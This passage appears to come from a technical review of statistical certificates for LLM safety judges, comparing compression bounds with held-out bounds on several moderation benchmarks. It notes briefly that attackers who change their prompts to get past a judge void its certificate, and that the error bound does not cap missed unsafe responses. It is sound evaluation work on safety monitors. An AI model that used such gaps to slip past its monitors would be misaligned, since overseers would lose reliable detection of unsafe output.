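The main advantage of these certificates is that they require no held-out labelled data. Lamb and colleagues compared them with a held-out bound, reserving between 0.1% and 50% of the data for it. Their certificates were tighter when the reserved share was tiny, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter at a share of about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

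Holding out data also removes the need to compress the adaptation. Suppose someone trains an ordinary LoRA judge on half of the Egida examples, and its error rises to 15% because it has less data. The Chernoff bound from the other 396 examples would be about 20%, far below the 36% to 39.5% in the table. A held-out bound therefore seems the better guarantee even with only 792 examples in total. The compression bound also explains the small gap between training and test error, which it ties to the fact that what the judge learnt can be described in few bits.

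#### What the judge's certificate depends on

The original model must not have been trained on the examples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of any overlap, but all four benchmarks are public, and BeaverTails and OpenAI Moderation are older than both families of judges. Computing the bound on newly written examples would rule out overlap.

The certificate also applies only to the model whose responses the judge was tested on, with the same system prompt, settings and mix of users. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Monitoring a different model requires collecting labelled responses from it and computing the bound again. The certificate also stops applying if attackers change their prompts to get past the judge, because this changes the distribution.

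Finally, the error rate combines false alarms with missed unsafe responses. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of 5%. A certificate of 17% therefore doesn't limit the share of unsafe responses that the judge calls safe. Limiting that share requires a separate bound computed on unsafe examples alone.

### Losses other than the error rate

For losses other than the error rate, being below the maximum loss is a weak test of a bound's usefulness, because a predictor that ignores its input often has a loss far below the maximum.

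Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the true label. A judge scores better when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which matters when an operator blocks responses above some threshold. The certificates were 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida. The Egida certificates are formally non-vacuous, but all are worse than the 0.25 scored by a judge that always answers 50%.

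Bazinet and colleagues' limits on cross-entropy show the same problem. On CIFAR-10 the largest possible loss was 9.21, and giving all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. The random-subset surrogate gave a limit of 0.69 and the stochastic network 1.42, which are informative. Pick-To-Learn gave 7.49, which is not. (These limits also need labels for the disagreement set.)

For the two review classifiers, they trained compressed surrogates to imitate the targets on unlabelled reviews. They used a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large mistakes and was at most 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a limit of 0.059, while the figures for GPT-2 were 0.010 and 0.152. If the loss compares the probability of the correct class with 1, as its maximum suggests, a constant prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.08, and only the DistilBERT limit is lower.
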